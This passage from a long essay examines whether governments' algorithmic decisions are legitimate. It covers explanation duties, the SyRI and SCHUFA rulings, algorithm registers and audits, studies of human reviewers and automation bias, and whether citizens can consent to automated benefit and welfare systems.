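The state cannot publish a short rule that explains how a model with millions of parameters reaches its results. Specialists can estimate which inputs mattered most, often by building a simpler model that imitates the complicated one. Pamuk points out that the imitation may be poor and that few people can interpret the results. Officials often do not understand the system either, so they and the public have to rely on experts, many of whom work for the company that sold the system.

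The Allegheny Family Screening Tool shows that this can happen even when an agency is open. The county published much of its data, commissioned outside evaluations and let a researcher watch the staff at work. The tool's designers reported that it had reduced racial bias. Other researchers found racial disparities in its predictions, and found that staff had lessened their effect by distrusting the scores. Another critic argued that the tool discriminated against the poor. As Pamuk notes, the dispute has stayed mostly among academics, and no democratic body has settled it.

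Relying on experts is not always a weakness, though. Houston's teachers also relied on an expert, who worked for them. Citizens depend on accountants to tell them whether a government has misspent their money. Whether some of the experts are independent, and whom they answer to, matters more than whether people rely on them.

### Are human officials any clearer?

We can't observe a caseworker's reasoning directly, and people often invent respectable reasons for decisions they made on a hunch. In Idaho, the decisions of the managers who reviewed appeals were harder to understand than the software's. The software listed its additions and subtractions, while one manager testified that she applied her own idea of "health and safety".

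The usual reply is that human officials can answer questions. Pamuk adds that a person can plead her own case to them, which automation tends to prevent. When the Idaho lawyers questioned that manager under oath, they asked how the department made sure that people with no family, guardian or willing volunteer could appeal. "I'm not aware that we do anything," she said. Winmill quoted the exchange in his ruling.

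It took a lawsuit to get that answer, however, and most people who telephone a benefits office never reach the person who decided.

Software has its own advantage because people can experiment on it. An auditor can rerun the residence-permit program with the two children removed and see the refusal become an approval. Loomis's judge can't go back and sentence him without having seen the scores. An agency that uses a model should therefore provide both an official who must answer questions about its decisions and a way for outsiders to test the model.

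### Who is owed the reasons

In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), Kate Vredenburgh bases the individual's claim on what she calls informed self-advocacy. People cannot opt out of the tax office or the welfare system, so they need to be able to look after their own interests there. They have to know the rules in advance so they can plan, and find out afterwards how the agency applied them so they can object. On this view, the mother should have been able to find out before she applied how the agency treats children, and keeping the rule from her would be wrong even if the rule were good.

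Seth Lazar argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024) that those who govern owe explanations to the political community as a whole. Citizens authorise them to use power and need to be able to tell whether they are using it properly. This duty covers cases that an individual right to an explanation would miss. For example, the public has reason to complain when an applicant gets a permit under an unlawful rule, even though the applicant does not. The philosopher John Danaher has a related worry that people will end up obeying systems whose reasoning they cannot follow.

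But people disagree about what counts as a good reason. Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, imagines a bank that refuses a loan and defends its scoring system by citing its past success, the science behind it or even divine providence. The customer may reject any of these. Explaining is an empty formality if the bank's standards always prevail, but letting the customer's standards always prevail means one stubborn person can block a good system.

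Binns's solution is to make the bank justify its system by public reason, which means giving reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept. The bank could appeal to equality of opportunity or to well-established science, but not to a religious doctrine. In an example Binns borrows from the philosopher David Estlund, a state would not be entitled to coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic teaching even if the Pope knew God's will.

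Pamuk objects that this leaves citizens too passive, because it measures a system against an ideal standard instead of letting them argue about it. But the two views are more compatible than she suggests, because public reason can rule out bad justifications but often leaves several good ones. The immigration agency could say that families need more savings because children are expensive to support, while its critics could say that families deserve more leniency because children need a secure home. Reasonable people could accept either argument, and elections and parliaments exist to choose between them.

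Pamuk wants what she calls a system-level justification, rather than another explanation of how the model works. Officials would have to defend the system's purpose, what it is designed to maximise, how well it does so, and who gains and loses from it. For "Catch and Revoke", they would have to explain how they had weighed wrongly cancelling a student's visa against missing someone who supported terrorism.

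Her best evidence is the British government's attempt to assign grades to school leavers in 2020, after the pandemic stopped their A-level exams. An algorithm predicted grades from each school's past results and from where pupils ranked within the school. Almost 40% of pupils got lower grades than they expected, and good pupils at large state schools lost the most. The public thought the algorithm unfair, but Pamuk argues that it would have satisfied Lazar's criteria, because the education secretary had authorised it, it followed rules, and it did not discriminate on any ground the law prohibits.

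She argues that people could see who was responsible because the government had explained its choices, such as its wish to prevent grade inflation. That probably helped, but pupils also received their grades on the same day and could compare them with their teachers' predictions. People who are refused a benefit don't know each other and have no similar predictions to compare with their results, so they need the government's figures much more. The head of the exams regulator and the education department's most senior civil servant left their posts, while the education secretary kept his for another year.

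Citizens also need evidence about what a system does in use. *Democratic Obligations and Technological Threats to Legitimacy* discusses PredPol, a program that predicts where crimes will happen. Police in Santa Cruz, California, reported 27% fewer burglaries in July 2011, during a trial of the program, than in July 2010. One month in one city is weak evidence that PredPol reduces burglary. Even strong evidence of that would not have justified the actions of police in Los Angeles, who sent helicopters over areas that predictive software had marked. The paper argues that when police use evidence to support more than it shows, citizens cannot properly judge the policy.

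### The SyRI judgment

A Dutch court struck down a system called SyRI (System Risk Indication) partly because the government disclosed too little about it. SyRI combined government records on matters such as work, taxes, benefits and housing to pick out people who might be committing fraud, and it was used in poorer neighbourhoods. The government would not disclose the risk model, arguing that fraudsters would adapt their behaviour, and it did not automatically tell people that SyRI had flagged them.

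Civil-rights groups and a trade union sued, and on 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim. But the government had revealed so little that the court could not check whether SyRI intruded on privacy more than necessary, or whether it discriminated against people who were poor or had a migrant background.

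Secrecy left Loomis unable to prove his case in Wisconsin, but in The Hague it counted against the state, which had to justify the intrusion and could not do so without showing how the system worked. The Dutch approach is fairer because only the state can produce the evidence. An agency may have good reason to hide its exact warning signs from fraudsters, but publishing the number of innocent people it investigates would not help anyone cheat.

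### Registers, impact assessments and audits

Citizens can request documents under freedom of information laws, but these laws work badly for algorithms, partly because people cannot ask about a system they have never heard of. In *Transparency's AI Problem*, Bloch-Wehba blames privatisation, secrecy and governments' practice of disclosing information only on request. Houston's school district repeatedly refused public-records requests about its teacher scores because the information belonged to SAS.

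Several governments have therefore started public registers. Britain made its standard form for describing algorithms compulsory for central government departments in 2024. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee complained that the register held only 33 records by January 2025. In an autumn 2023 survey, 32 of 87 public bodies had told the National Audit Office that they already used AI. The figures are not directly comparable, because the form also covers some simpler algorithms, but the register was almost certainly missing many systems.

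In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems, including experiments, at 70 government organisations. About 5% of them were in the public register. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems.

American federal agencies listed more than 1,700 uses of AI in their inventories for 2024, over twice as many as the year before. These lists leave out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. In 2023, congressional auditors found that 15 of 20 agencies had given incomplete or inaccurate information in earlier inventories. Canada published its first federal AI register, with more than 400 systems, in November 2025.

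A useful register entry for a fraud-detection model would give the number of honest claims it wrongly stops, the name of the official in charge and the way to appeal. A description such as "helps officials to detect fraud" is not enough, because it would be true whether the model wrongly stopped 20 honest claims or 80.

Impact assessments require agencies to answer harder questions, and to do so before the system is in use. Canadian agencies must fill in a questionnaire that sorts each automated decision system into one of four levels, according to the harm it could do, and they must publish the result. At the two highest levels, a person has to make the final decision. But the agency that wants the system answers the questions itself, which gives it an incentive to underestimate the harm.

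Audits avoid that problem if the auditor is independent. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms the Dutch government was using and found that six failed its basic requirements. State auditors can read confidential code without publishing it, which answers most objections about trade secrets and fraudsters. They can also test how a system treats different groups and describe the results in words that a member of parliament can use to question the minister. This largely answers Pamuk's worry about experts, because the auditors do not work for the company that sold the system or the department that bought it.

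## Does a human reviewer keep the decision accountable?

An auditor may find that a fraud model wrongly stops 80 honest claims, but somebody still has to handle those claims. Lawmakers usually want a human reviewer to do this, either by checking the model's output before it takes effect or by reconsidering it when someone objects. A reviewer fits into the existing chain of accountability because a manager can discipline her and a tribunal can question her. Human review also seems to combine a machine's consistency with a person's ability to make exceptions. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that rely on human oversight, and concluded that most of the evidence is against such policies.

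### What the law requires

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows such decisions when they are necessary for a contract, when a law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or when the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their side, contest the result and demand that a human intervene.

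The word "solely" leaves a loophole, since a bank or agency can have an employee click "confirm" and then deny that the decision was automated. The Court of Justice of the European Union partly closed it in *Case C-634/21* (2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, the German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score but would not reveal how it weighted the factors, and argued that the lenders made the decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low.

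The Court of Justice held that a credit score that plays a determining role in a bank's lending decision is itself a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, nobody would have to explain the refusal to the loan applicant. SCHUFA, the credit agency, would not have to explain it because it had not made the decision, and the bank generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Producing such a score is therefore unlawful unless one of Article 22's exceptions applies.

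The same reasoning should cover a housing agency whose caseworkers stop nearly every benefit that a model flags, although the SCHUFA case concerned a score that one company passed to another. The judges did not say how much reliance is too much, so an agency has a reason to make its staff disagree with the model now and then, even when it is right. Green points out that British and European guidance also treats constant agreement as a sign that nobody is actually reviewing the decisions. That test would cast the most suspicion on an excellent model, because reviewers would rarely have reason to disagree with it.

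Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is more specific about the reviewer's job. Developers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, notice malfunctions, stay alert to the danger of relying on them too much, and override or stop them. The EU has now adopted the delay to these requirements that the Commission proposed in 2025. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, days before the original deadline. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new deadline as 2 December 2027 for systems such as those that assess benefit claims.

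Britain has loosened its rules on automated decisions. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, lets organisations fully automate most decisions that significantly affect people. They must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, remain more tightly restricted. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes this as a shift from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The Public Law Project's *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* objected that, unless a decision used sensitive data, people would lose the right to meaningful human involvement in it.

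The charity was right about the loss, but the Act does improve the definition of a solely automated decision. A decision now counts as solely automated unless it has "meaningful human involvement", so having an official click through a list does not exempt it from the rules. However, ministers can specify, in regulations approved by Parliament, which cases have meaningful involvement. Government departments use these systems, so ministers could be setting the standard for their own staff. The test for the intelligence services is weaker, because a person only needs an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision.

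### What a reviewer needs

None of the policies Green surveyed defines meaningful oversight precisely, but it requires at least enough time to read each case. If an agency has five reviewers working 40 hours a week and 10,000 flagged cases to clear each week, they have an average of 72 seconds per case, working without breaks. Reading someone's bank statements and tenancy agreement properly might take 15 minutes. At that rate, the five reviewers could clear 800 cases a week, and the agency would need 63 reviewers to clear all 10,000.

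A reviewer who sees only the score and a summary is checking the model against itself, however much time she has. She needs the original documents and a way to contact the claimant. She also needs to know benefit law and the model's usual mistakes, and to be able to change the outcome herself. TechDispatch (2025), a publication of the EU's data protection supervisor, warns organisations against assuming that overseers know what to do, are able to do it and have suitable intentions.

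An agency can also penalise disagreement without meaning to. Suppose a reviewer can accept the model's advice with one click but must spend ten minutes writing a justification whenever she overrules it. Each disagreement then takes time she could have spent on eight other cases. If she clears a claim that turns out to be fraudulent, her manager will ask why she ignored the warning, but if she stops an honest claim, she can say she followed the system. The written reasons are worth having because auditors can learn from them. The agency could also require them for a random sample of the cases where she agrees, so that agreeing isn't always easier.

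### Deferring too much and overruling badly

Automation bias is the tendency to check less carefully once a machine has given an answer. People overlook problems that the machine did not flag and follow its advice even when other evidence contradicts it. Green cites a study of London police officers using live facial recognition, who judged its matches to be correct about three times as often as they were. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. In some experiments, explanations of the machine's advice led people to trust it more when it was wrong.

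A reviewer who overrules a model more often can make its decisions worse. Suppose a model makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 are wrong. A reviewer who accepts them all leaves 100 errors. If she overrules 100 recommendations and is right about 30 of them, she corrects 30 errors and adds 70 new ones, leaving 140. When both kinds of mistake are equally serious, overruling the model helps only if she is right more than half the times she does it. Green cites studies of American judges who often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and who were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

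People may also follow advice selectively, when it fits a stereotype. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested this in three Dutch experiments in which participants judged teachers with the help of a prediction about their performance. In the first two, with 605 and 904 participants, people trusted an algorithm no more than a human expert when other evidence contradicted the advice. In the second, participants were more likely to follow a negative prediction about a teacher from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether it came from an algorithm or a person. The third, with 1,345 civil servants, showed no such selective adherence. It took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which the researchers think had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but these experiments still provide no evidence of selective adherence among officials.

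The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger experiment on discrimination, reported by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The participants were 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose one applicant for a job or a loan from each of 12 pairs, and was paid according to how well a chosen applicant performed. About a third had no AI advice, another third had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" model that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of model they had.

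Participants were no more likely to follow the fair model than the discriminatory one, and followed neither closely. When a model gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always taking the advice. Without AI, they had tended to favour women. With the fair model they no longer did, and with the discriminatory model they discriminated against women. The researchers attribute the low compliance to algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. But the change in how participants treated women suggests that a system can influence people even when they distrust it.

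In follow-up interviews, participants put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for more guidance on when to override the AI. They were paid a few euros to make private hiring and lending decisions, so officials who must give legal reasons might behave differently.

### Officials at work

In *Prediction versus Discretion*, Rambjer (2025) studied decisions that the Swedish Public Employment Service made in 2022. Its algorithm estimates how likely each jobseeker is to find work and recommends support programmes for those at the greatest risk of long-term unemployment. Caseworkers can depart from a recommendation but must record a reason when they reject a specific programme. The booking system assigns jobseekers to caseworkers more or less at random, so Rambjer could estimate what would have happened if everyone had followed the algorithm.

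Among people whom caseworkers left to look for work on their own, the share who found it was 1.3 percentage points lower than it would have been under the algorithm. This suggests that caseworkers left out some people who needed help more than those they chose. Only 20% of caseworkers did better than the algorithm on this measure. Caseworkers also gave more places to native Swedes, correcting what Rambjer considers a bias in favour of immigrants, but employment among natives then fell. Rambjer doubts that poor predictions explain all of this and thinks caseworkers were partly pursuing other aims. If so, the agency should find out what those aims were, because nobody had authorised caseworkers to replace the official ones.

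Child welfare staff in Douglas County, Colorado, mostly kept to their own judgement when they were shown a model's risk scores. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, read transcripts of meetings where teams decided which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The transcripts covered 207 reports, and the county had randomly selected which teams could see a score from 1 to 20. The researchers found only two instances of staff changing a decision because of a high score. Staff took little notice of middling scores and found reasons to dismiss the ones they disagreed with, such as the model's reliance on old records. The tool was new, so staff may have used it more later.

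Other studies of child protection are more encouraging. In *Better Together*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomly varied whether staff who allocated investigations had access to an algorithm. Access reduced child injuries by 29% and also reduced the agency's surveillance of Black children. Staff paid closer attention to other information that the algorithm emphasised. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) looked at a period when Pennsylvania's Allegheny tool sometimes displayed the wrong score. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, even when overruling them required a supervisor's approval.

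These results conflict less than they seem, because the studies made different comparisons. Grimon and Mills compared staff who had an algorithm with staff who did not, while Rambjer compared caseworkers who had an algorithm with the algorithm on its own. An algorithm can improve people's decisions even if they would do better still by always following it. So an agency that shows its staff do better with an algorithm has not shown that they can protect the public from the algorithm's mistakes. The Allegheny study is better evidence that staff can do this, but its staff were experienced and could look at records the score did not reflect.

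### The case for keeping a person

Most of these studies measure how accurate or fair the decisions are, but a reviewer can also give someone a hearing. The woman who moved three times to escape a violent ex-husband can explain this to a caseworker, but a model that counts changes of address can't take her reason into account. Anyone who met the amputee in Arkansas would have doubted the record that he had "no foot problems". A reviewer is most useful when she can learn something that the model doesn't have in its data, and is much less likely to improve on its output by weighing the same facts again.

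The point at which a reviewer should overrule also changes if she reviews only refusals. If a wrongful refusal does four times as much harm as a wrongful grant, overturning a refusal is worthwhile whenever there is more than a one-in-five chance that it is wrong. A generous reviewer could be mistaken in most of the cases she overturns and still do more good than harm.

With a human reviewer, the claimant also has a named person who must answer for the decision, and this may improve the reviewer's work. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites research in which social accountability, meaning that people expect to justify themselves to others, reduced automation bias. An agency that wants careful reviewers should therefore tell claimants who their reviewers are and have the reviewers explain some of their decisions in person.

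But the person held accountable may be the wrong one, as Elish found with operators after accidents. Detroit police arrested an innocent Black man after a false facial-recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the investigators. So did the police chief, who said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective deserved some blame for relying on a clearly incorrect match, but Green argues that the chief and the companies were more responsible because they had chosen to use such a system.

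Green thinks the promise of human review also made the Wisconsin Supreme Court too willing to accept COMPAS in the Loomis case. The court allowed the risk scores partly because the judge could disregard them and would have passed the same sentence without them. But showing a judge the scores only makes sense if they are meant to change some sentences, so the court needed to ask whether they were good enough to do that.

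### Justifying the system first

Green would keep human oversight where it works, but would require an agency to write a report justifying an algorithm's use before adopting it for any high-stakes decision. He would ban some uses, including facial recognition by the police, however accurate the algorithms became. For other uses, he would consider how much discretion the decision needs and whether independent evidence shows that the algorithm is trustworthy.

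| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides, alone or with some supervision | People decide, using the algorithm only if research shows that it helps them |
| Untrustworthy algorithm | People decide, using the algorithm only if research shows that it helps them | People decide without it |

A reliable program that compares a claimant's income with a fixed limit belongs at the top left. Judging whether she had a good reason to keep moving takes far more discretion, so a person should do it. Before having staff and an algorithm work together, the agency would have to test the combination in a laboratory, first with ordinary people and then with its own staff. After adopting it, the agency would track when staff overruled the algorithm and check for racial disparities.

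The agency would then publish its report and wait for approval from the public or an elected body. Green bases this proposal partly on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. The council discusses each proposal at a public meeting. State and federal agencies could instead use the procedure for making regulations, in which they invite comments and must respond to them. If the system later harmed people, officials would have to explain why they had adopted it, and could not simply blame whoever had clicked "confirm".

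Green would have people decide by default until the agency proves that an algorithm would help, which could keep bad human decisions in place for years. Laboratory tests also cannot show whether fewer children get hurt. Grimon and Mills could find that out only because an agency let its staff use an algorithm on real cases. Green's procedure would work better if elected bodies could approve short trials with a fixed end date.

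Councillors may be as tempted as caseworkers to approve whatever is put in front of them. But they would approve a system once, with months to think about it, instead of approving 10,000 cases a week, and voters can remove them.

Prior approval would still not help the woman whose claim the model wrongly flags, so the agency should keep its five reviewers. They could phone people before stopping their benefits, and at 15 minutes a call they could hear from 800 people a week. If the model flags 10,000, the agency should raise the threshold until the model flags no more people than the reviewers can hear from. The agency would then miss some fraud, and could ask the legislature for more reviewers if the missed fraud cost too much.

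## Can people consent to being governed by algorithms?

When a council approves a model for detecting fraud, it decides for every resident, including those who would have refused. Consent theorists think this needs a special justification because, in their view, people are naturally free and nobody may rule them without their agreement. If people have agreed to be governed, they have chosen to let the government give them orders. Philosophers disagree about what counts as agreement, so they reach very different conclusions about when people have consented to an agency's use of algorithms.

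### Locke's traveller and Hume's passenger

Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* distinguishes express consent from tacit consent. People consent expressly when they declare that they are joining a society, as immigrants do today when they take an oath of citizenship. They consent tacitly by owning land in a country, lodging there for a week or even travelling on its roads. Tacit consent obliges them to obey the country's laws for as long as they enjoy these benefits.

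Hardly anyone has expressly consented to an agency's methods, though the agency could ask each claimant to sign a form. But everyone has tacitly consented if using a road is enough. By that standard, a woman who claims housing benefit has consented to the agency's fraud model, just as she had consented to the caseworkers it replaced. Because nobody can avoid giving this kind of consent, it can't help anyone tell a legitimate system from an illegitimate one.

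In *Of the Original Contract*, Hume compared Locke's view to claiming that a man carried aboard a ship asleep consents to the captain's rule because he does not jump into the sea and drown. Hume argued that a poor labourer who speaks no foreign language and lives day to day on his wages has no real choice about leaving his country. He thought people consent tacitly only if they believe the matter is up to them. His best example was a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its government and laws. By that standard, someone who moved to a country knowing that computers decided its benefit claims might have consented to this, but a woman who was born there and first learns of it from a refusal letter has not.

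Hume called consent "the best and most sacred" foundation of government, but he thought it was extremely rare. Even in the English Revolution of 1688, he pointed out, a majority of 700 men chose the new monarchy for nearly ten million people. He compared the claim that people consent to a government by staying in its country to saying that a man carried onto a ship asleep consents to the captain's authority by staying aboard, when he could leave only by jumping into the sea. Hume's argument defeats the claim that citizens have already consented to automated government, but an agency can do better than the captain if it gives people another way to have their cases decided.

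### When silence counts

In an example from Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, a chairman announces that next week's board meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday, and asks for objections. Nobody speaks. A. John Simmons argues that the members really have consented, because their silence meets five conditions:

1. They know that the situation calls for their consent.
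2. They have a reasonable time to object and know how to do it.
3. They know when that time ends.
4. Objecting is reasonably easy.
5. Objecting would not do them serious harm.

If the chairman had asked objectors to cut off an arm, their silence would have meant nothing.

Suppose a benefits website displays a notice saying that anyone who continues agrees to let a computer decide their claim. A clear and prominent notice could meet the first three conditions. It also meets the fourth, since anyone can close the page. But it fails the fifth for a claimant who needs the money for rent.

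Simmons thinks very few citizens have consented to their governments, even tacitly. Many people vote without intending to consent to anything, and most have never faced a clear choice between staying in their country on its terms and leaving. In *Justification and Legitimacy*, he calls the idea that most people have deliberately taken on political obligations "not even approximately true".

A person can receive a benefit without accepting it. Simmons imagines a mad doctor who kidnaps him and injects him with a drug that makes him stronger and more intelligent. A claimant whose money arrives sooner because a model approved her claim may be in a similar position, if she had no say in how the agency decided it. She accepted the money, and fairness to other taxpayers may oblige her to report her income honestly, but that duty does not give the agency permission to use the model.

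### Would she have agreed?

Some philosophers ask what people would agree to if they chose rationally. John Rawls imagined people choosing the principles of their society without knowing whether they would be rich or poor. An agency could defend its model this way. If the model pays honest claimants in two days instead of six weeks, and wrongly stops fewer claims than caseworkers did, a person who did not know whether she would be a claimant or a taxpayer would probably choose it.

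But a good enough system could pass this test without the agency asking anyone. The philosopher Jean Hampton objected that hypothetical consent implies a "Platonic conception of political authority", after Plato's proposal that exceptionally wise and virtuous philosophers should rule. The quality of the rulers then justifies their authority, and consent adds nothing. Surgeons rely on hypothetical consent when they operate on an unconscious patient only because they cannot ask her, but an agency can ask the people it governs.

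Hypothetical consent is still useful for criticising a system, since a system that no rational claimant would choose is probably bad. It is less useful for choosing between acceptable systems, because rational people could disagree about how to weigh missed frauds against wrongly stopped claims.

### Consent, public reason and votes

Many writers on automated decisions follow the sociologist Max Weber in treating legitimacy as a matter of public belief. Stone and Mittelstadt object that neither public belief nor good performance gives anyone the right to decide. Apartheid South Africa had no right to govern, yet its laws against murder were worth enforcing. An agency could likewise do a lot of good with a benefits model it had no right to use.

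Stone and Mittelstadt examine consent as one of three possible sources of that right. Consent has to be informed and voluntary, but people often do not know that a system is judging them, and some will never understand it well even if explanations improve. They may also have no alternative, because there is only one provider, every provider uses such a system, or the one school without algorithmic admissions is too far away. Poorer people have the fewest alternatives, so they would be the most likely to live under systems they had not validly consented to. Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that consent can work only when the stakes are low.

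Consent to an algorithm is more doubtful when people have no alternative than when they don't understand how it works. Patients can consent to anaesthetics without knowing how the drugs work, because they know the main risks and can refuse. A claimant could similarly agree to the use of a model if she knew how often it was wrong and what she could do about a mistake.

Public reason works better for constitutional questions than for details. Reasonable citizens can agree that everyone deserves a fair trial and still disagree about how many harmless defendants a court should detain to prevent one crime. Stone and Mittelstadt allow that public reason may still be enough for a system that has become part of society's basic structure, or for one used within a group, such as a profession, whose members share many beliefs.

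Democratic authorisation can settle a question even when people keep disagreeing, because it gives each of them equal influence over the result. Stone and Mittelstadt answer three objections to it:

1. Millions of people cannot vote on every system. They do not have to, if they can choose their representatives, hold them to their policies and contest their decisions.
2. Voters lack technical knowledge. But legislatures already set the rules for insurance companies without calculating anyone's premium.
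3. Rich people have more political influence. This makes authorisation weaker, but a fairly equal process still provides some legitimacy.

Their second answer is too simple for a fraud model, whose threshold looks technical but determines how many honest people lose their benefits. But they are right to prefer democratic authorisation, because it is the only one of the three that can justify using a system on someone who objects.

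### Ways of asking

Governments have several practical ways to get people's agreement, and some justify much more than others.

| Device | Who agrees | What refusing costs | What it can justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on a statute | A majority, through representatives | Nothing, but the losers must still obey | Using the system on everyone |
| Opt-out | People who know they can leave and choose to stay | The effort of opting out, plus any worse treatment afterwards | Using the system on those people |
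| Choice of a human service | People who pick the automated service | Any extra delay or inconvenience | Using the system on those people |
| Clicking to accept | Anyone who clicks | Often the benefit itself | Very little |

A state could not run on individual consent alone. If people could opt out of fraud checks, fraudsters would opt out first. Legislators have to decide whether an agency checks claims, but they can let each claimant choose whether a person or a computer checks theirs. Letting claimants opt out of a default computer check is a weaker version of this choice, because those who have never heard of the option appear to have agreed.

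Clicking to accept is the weakest way to show consent. In *Forms and conditions*, Simmons (1998) does not count an agreement as valid consent if one side gets it through coercion, exploitation or an unfair bargaining advantage, and a benefits office has an enormous advantage over someone who cannot pay her rent. Meta changed how it handled data worldwide to comply with Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, but Mei and Broyde think it did so to avoid fines, including one of €1.2 billion, rather than because it agreed with the law. If compliance is not evidence that a company of that size agrees, a claimant's click is even weaker evidence. The GDPR's preamble states that consent is unlikely to be free when there is a clear imbalance of power, especially if the other party is a public authority.

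Even a choice between a computer and a person can be unfair. Suppose an agency offers people a decision by computer in two days or by a caseworker in ten weeks. A woman with £300 in savings pays £200 a week in rent. Her rent over ten weeks would be £2,000, so she picks the computer. A man with £5,000 in savings also picks the computer, but only he had a real choice, because he could have afforded to wait.

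In Plato's *Crito*, Socrates imagines the laws of Athens telling him that any citizen who disliked them could have left with all his property. Simmons finds this fairer offer a much more plausible basis for consent than Locke's. A benefits agency could offer something similar by letting the woman choose a caseworker without losing money. It might decide claims equally quickly either way, or pay her provisionally while she waits.

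Letting claimants choose a caseworker need not be expensive. Suppose an agency handles 100,000 claims a year and 5% of claimants choose a caseworker. If each of those claims takes two hours, the work comes to 10,000 hours, or about six full-time staff. If half choose a caseworker, the agency needs more than sixty staff, but it also learns that its system has a serious problem.

### Changing one's mind

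Consent also has to be revocable. Locke thought that express consent bound a person for life unless the government dissolved or cast her out, while tacit consent ended when she gave up what she enjoyed under the government. Lifelong consent would be a bad rule for software, because an agency may replace a model a few months after someone agrees to its use. Where a company or agency relies on consent to use someone's data, the GDPR lets that person withdraw consent at any time and requires withdrawing it to be as easy as giving it. But withdrawal does not undo what has already happened, so if an agency has used a model to refuse a claim, the claimant also needs a right to a fresh decision by a person.

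Voters also need to be able to change their minds. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, warn that a government that automates its work may lose the staff who knew how to do it, making the change hard to reverse. Repealing the law that introduced a model achieves little if no caseworkers are left to take over.

Locke held that a father cannot bind his son by his own promises. Hume replied that human generations overlap, unlike those of butterflies, so a country has no natural moment to ask everyone again for consent. That is a good argument against reopening a whole constitution, but a legislature can easily put an expiry date on the law behind a benefits model. Legislators would then have to vote about every five years to keep it, and the agency would have to retain enough caseworkers to make a "no" vote possible.

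### What people tell pollsters

Most Americans accept AI in some government work but not in decisions about how to govern. Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025) surveyed 5,023 adults in June 2025 for the Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*. Respondents could say that AI should play a big role, a small role or no role in various areas, or that they were not sure. Seventy percent accepted at least a small role for AI in finding fraud in benefit claims, and 61% accepted one in identifying suspects in a crime. But 60% opposed any role for AI in decisions about how to govern the country, according to Axios' *Most Americans don't want AI doing everything* (2025).

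These answers are compatible, because searching for fraud serves a policy that someone else has chosen. But "at least a small role" could mean anything from flagging a claim for an official to stopping the payment, so the 70% figure does not show support for automated refusals. In the same survey, 57% said they had little or no control over whether AI was used in their lives, and 61% wanted more control over how it was used.

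Wuttke and colleagues tested how much people's answers depend on what they know. They had 1,198 people in Britain read about three areas of government work: tax, welfare and bail. Some descriptions had officials doing the work, while others had AI doing it and listed benefits such as greater efficiency. A third group listed the same benefits of AI but also described one risk, such as decisions that people could not effectively challenge. After each description, participants said how far they agreed with statements such as "we are losing control over the important decisions of government", and whether the state should use more AI, less AI or about the same amount.

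When people read only about the benefits, their average trust in government rose from 3.21 to 3.71. Their sense of losing control also rose, by about a third of a point from 4.14 on a seven-point scale. When they read about a risk as well, their sense of losing control reached about 5.4, trust fell below the level for human officials, and between 66% and 71% wanted the state to use less AI. The researchers warn of "failure by success", in which early gains attract support that disappears as people learn about the drawbacks. Participants answered minutes after reading about invented systems, so real opinion might change less. Still, an agency that advertises only faster payments should not treat the approval it gets as informed.

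Surveys like these measure acceptance, which is an attitude, but Simmons points out that the consent that creates obligations is an act. Someone can approve of a system without agreeing to be governed by it. Favourable answers also cannot count as consent from people who answered "no" or were never asked. Stone and Mittelstadt suggest that people may judge these systems too favourably because software seems objective.

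Public opinion is still valuable to a democracy. Stone and Mittelstadt note that it can force powerful organisations to change, as campaigns against sweatshops did with Nike and Apple. Representatives have a good reason to reconsider a system that most people oppose, but the legislature still has to authorise even a popular one.

### Letting an AI agent speak for you

*Building Political Superintelligence*, an essay by a political economist on the website Free Systems, proposes giving every citizen a tireless AI delegate. Voters have little time to monitor their representatives, who can therefore grow lazy or favour special interests. The delegate could follow school board meetings, claim benefits its user had overlooked, comment on proposed regulations and suggest how to vote. It might also help make policy under human supervision.

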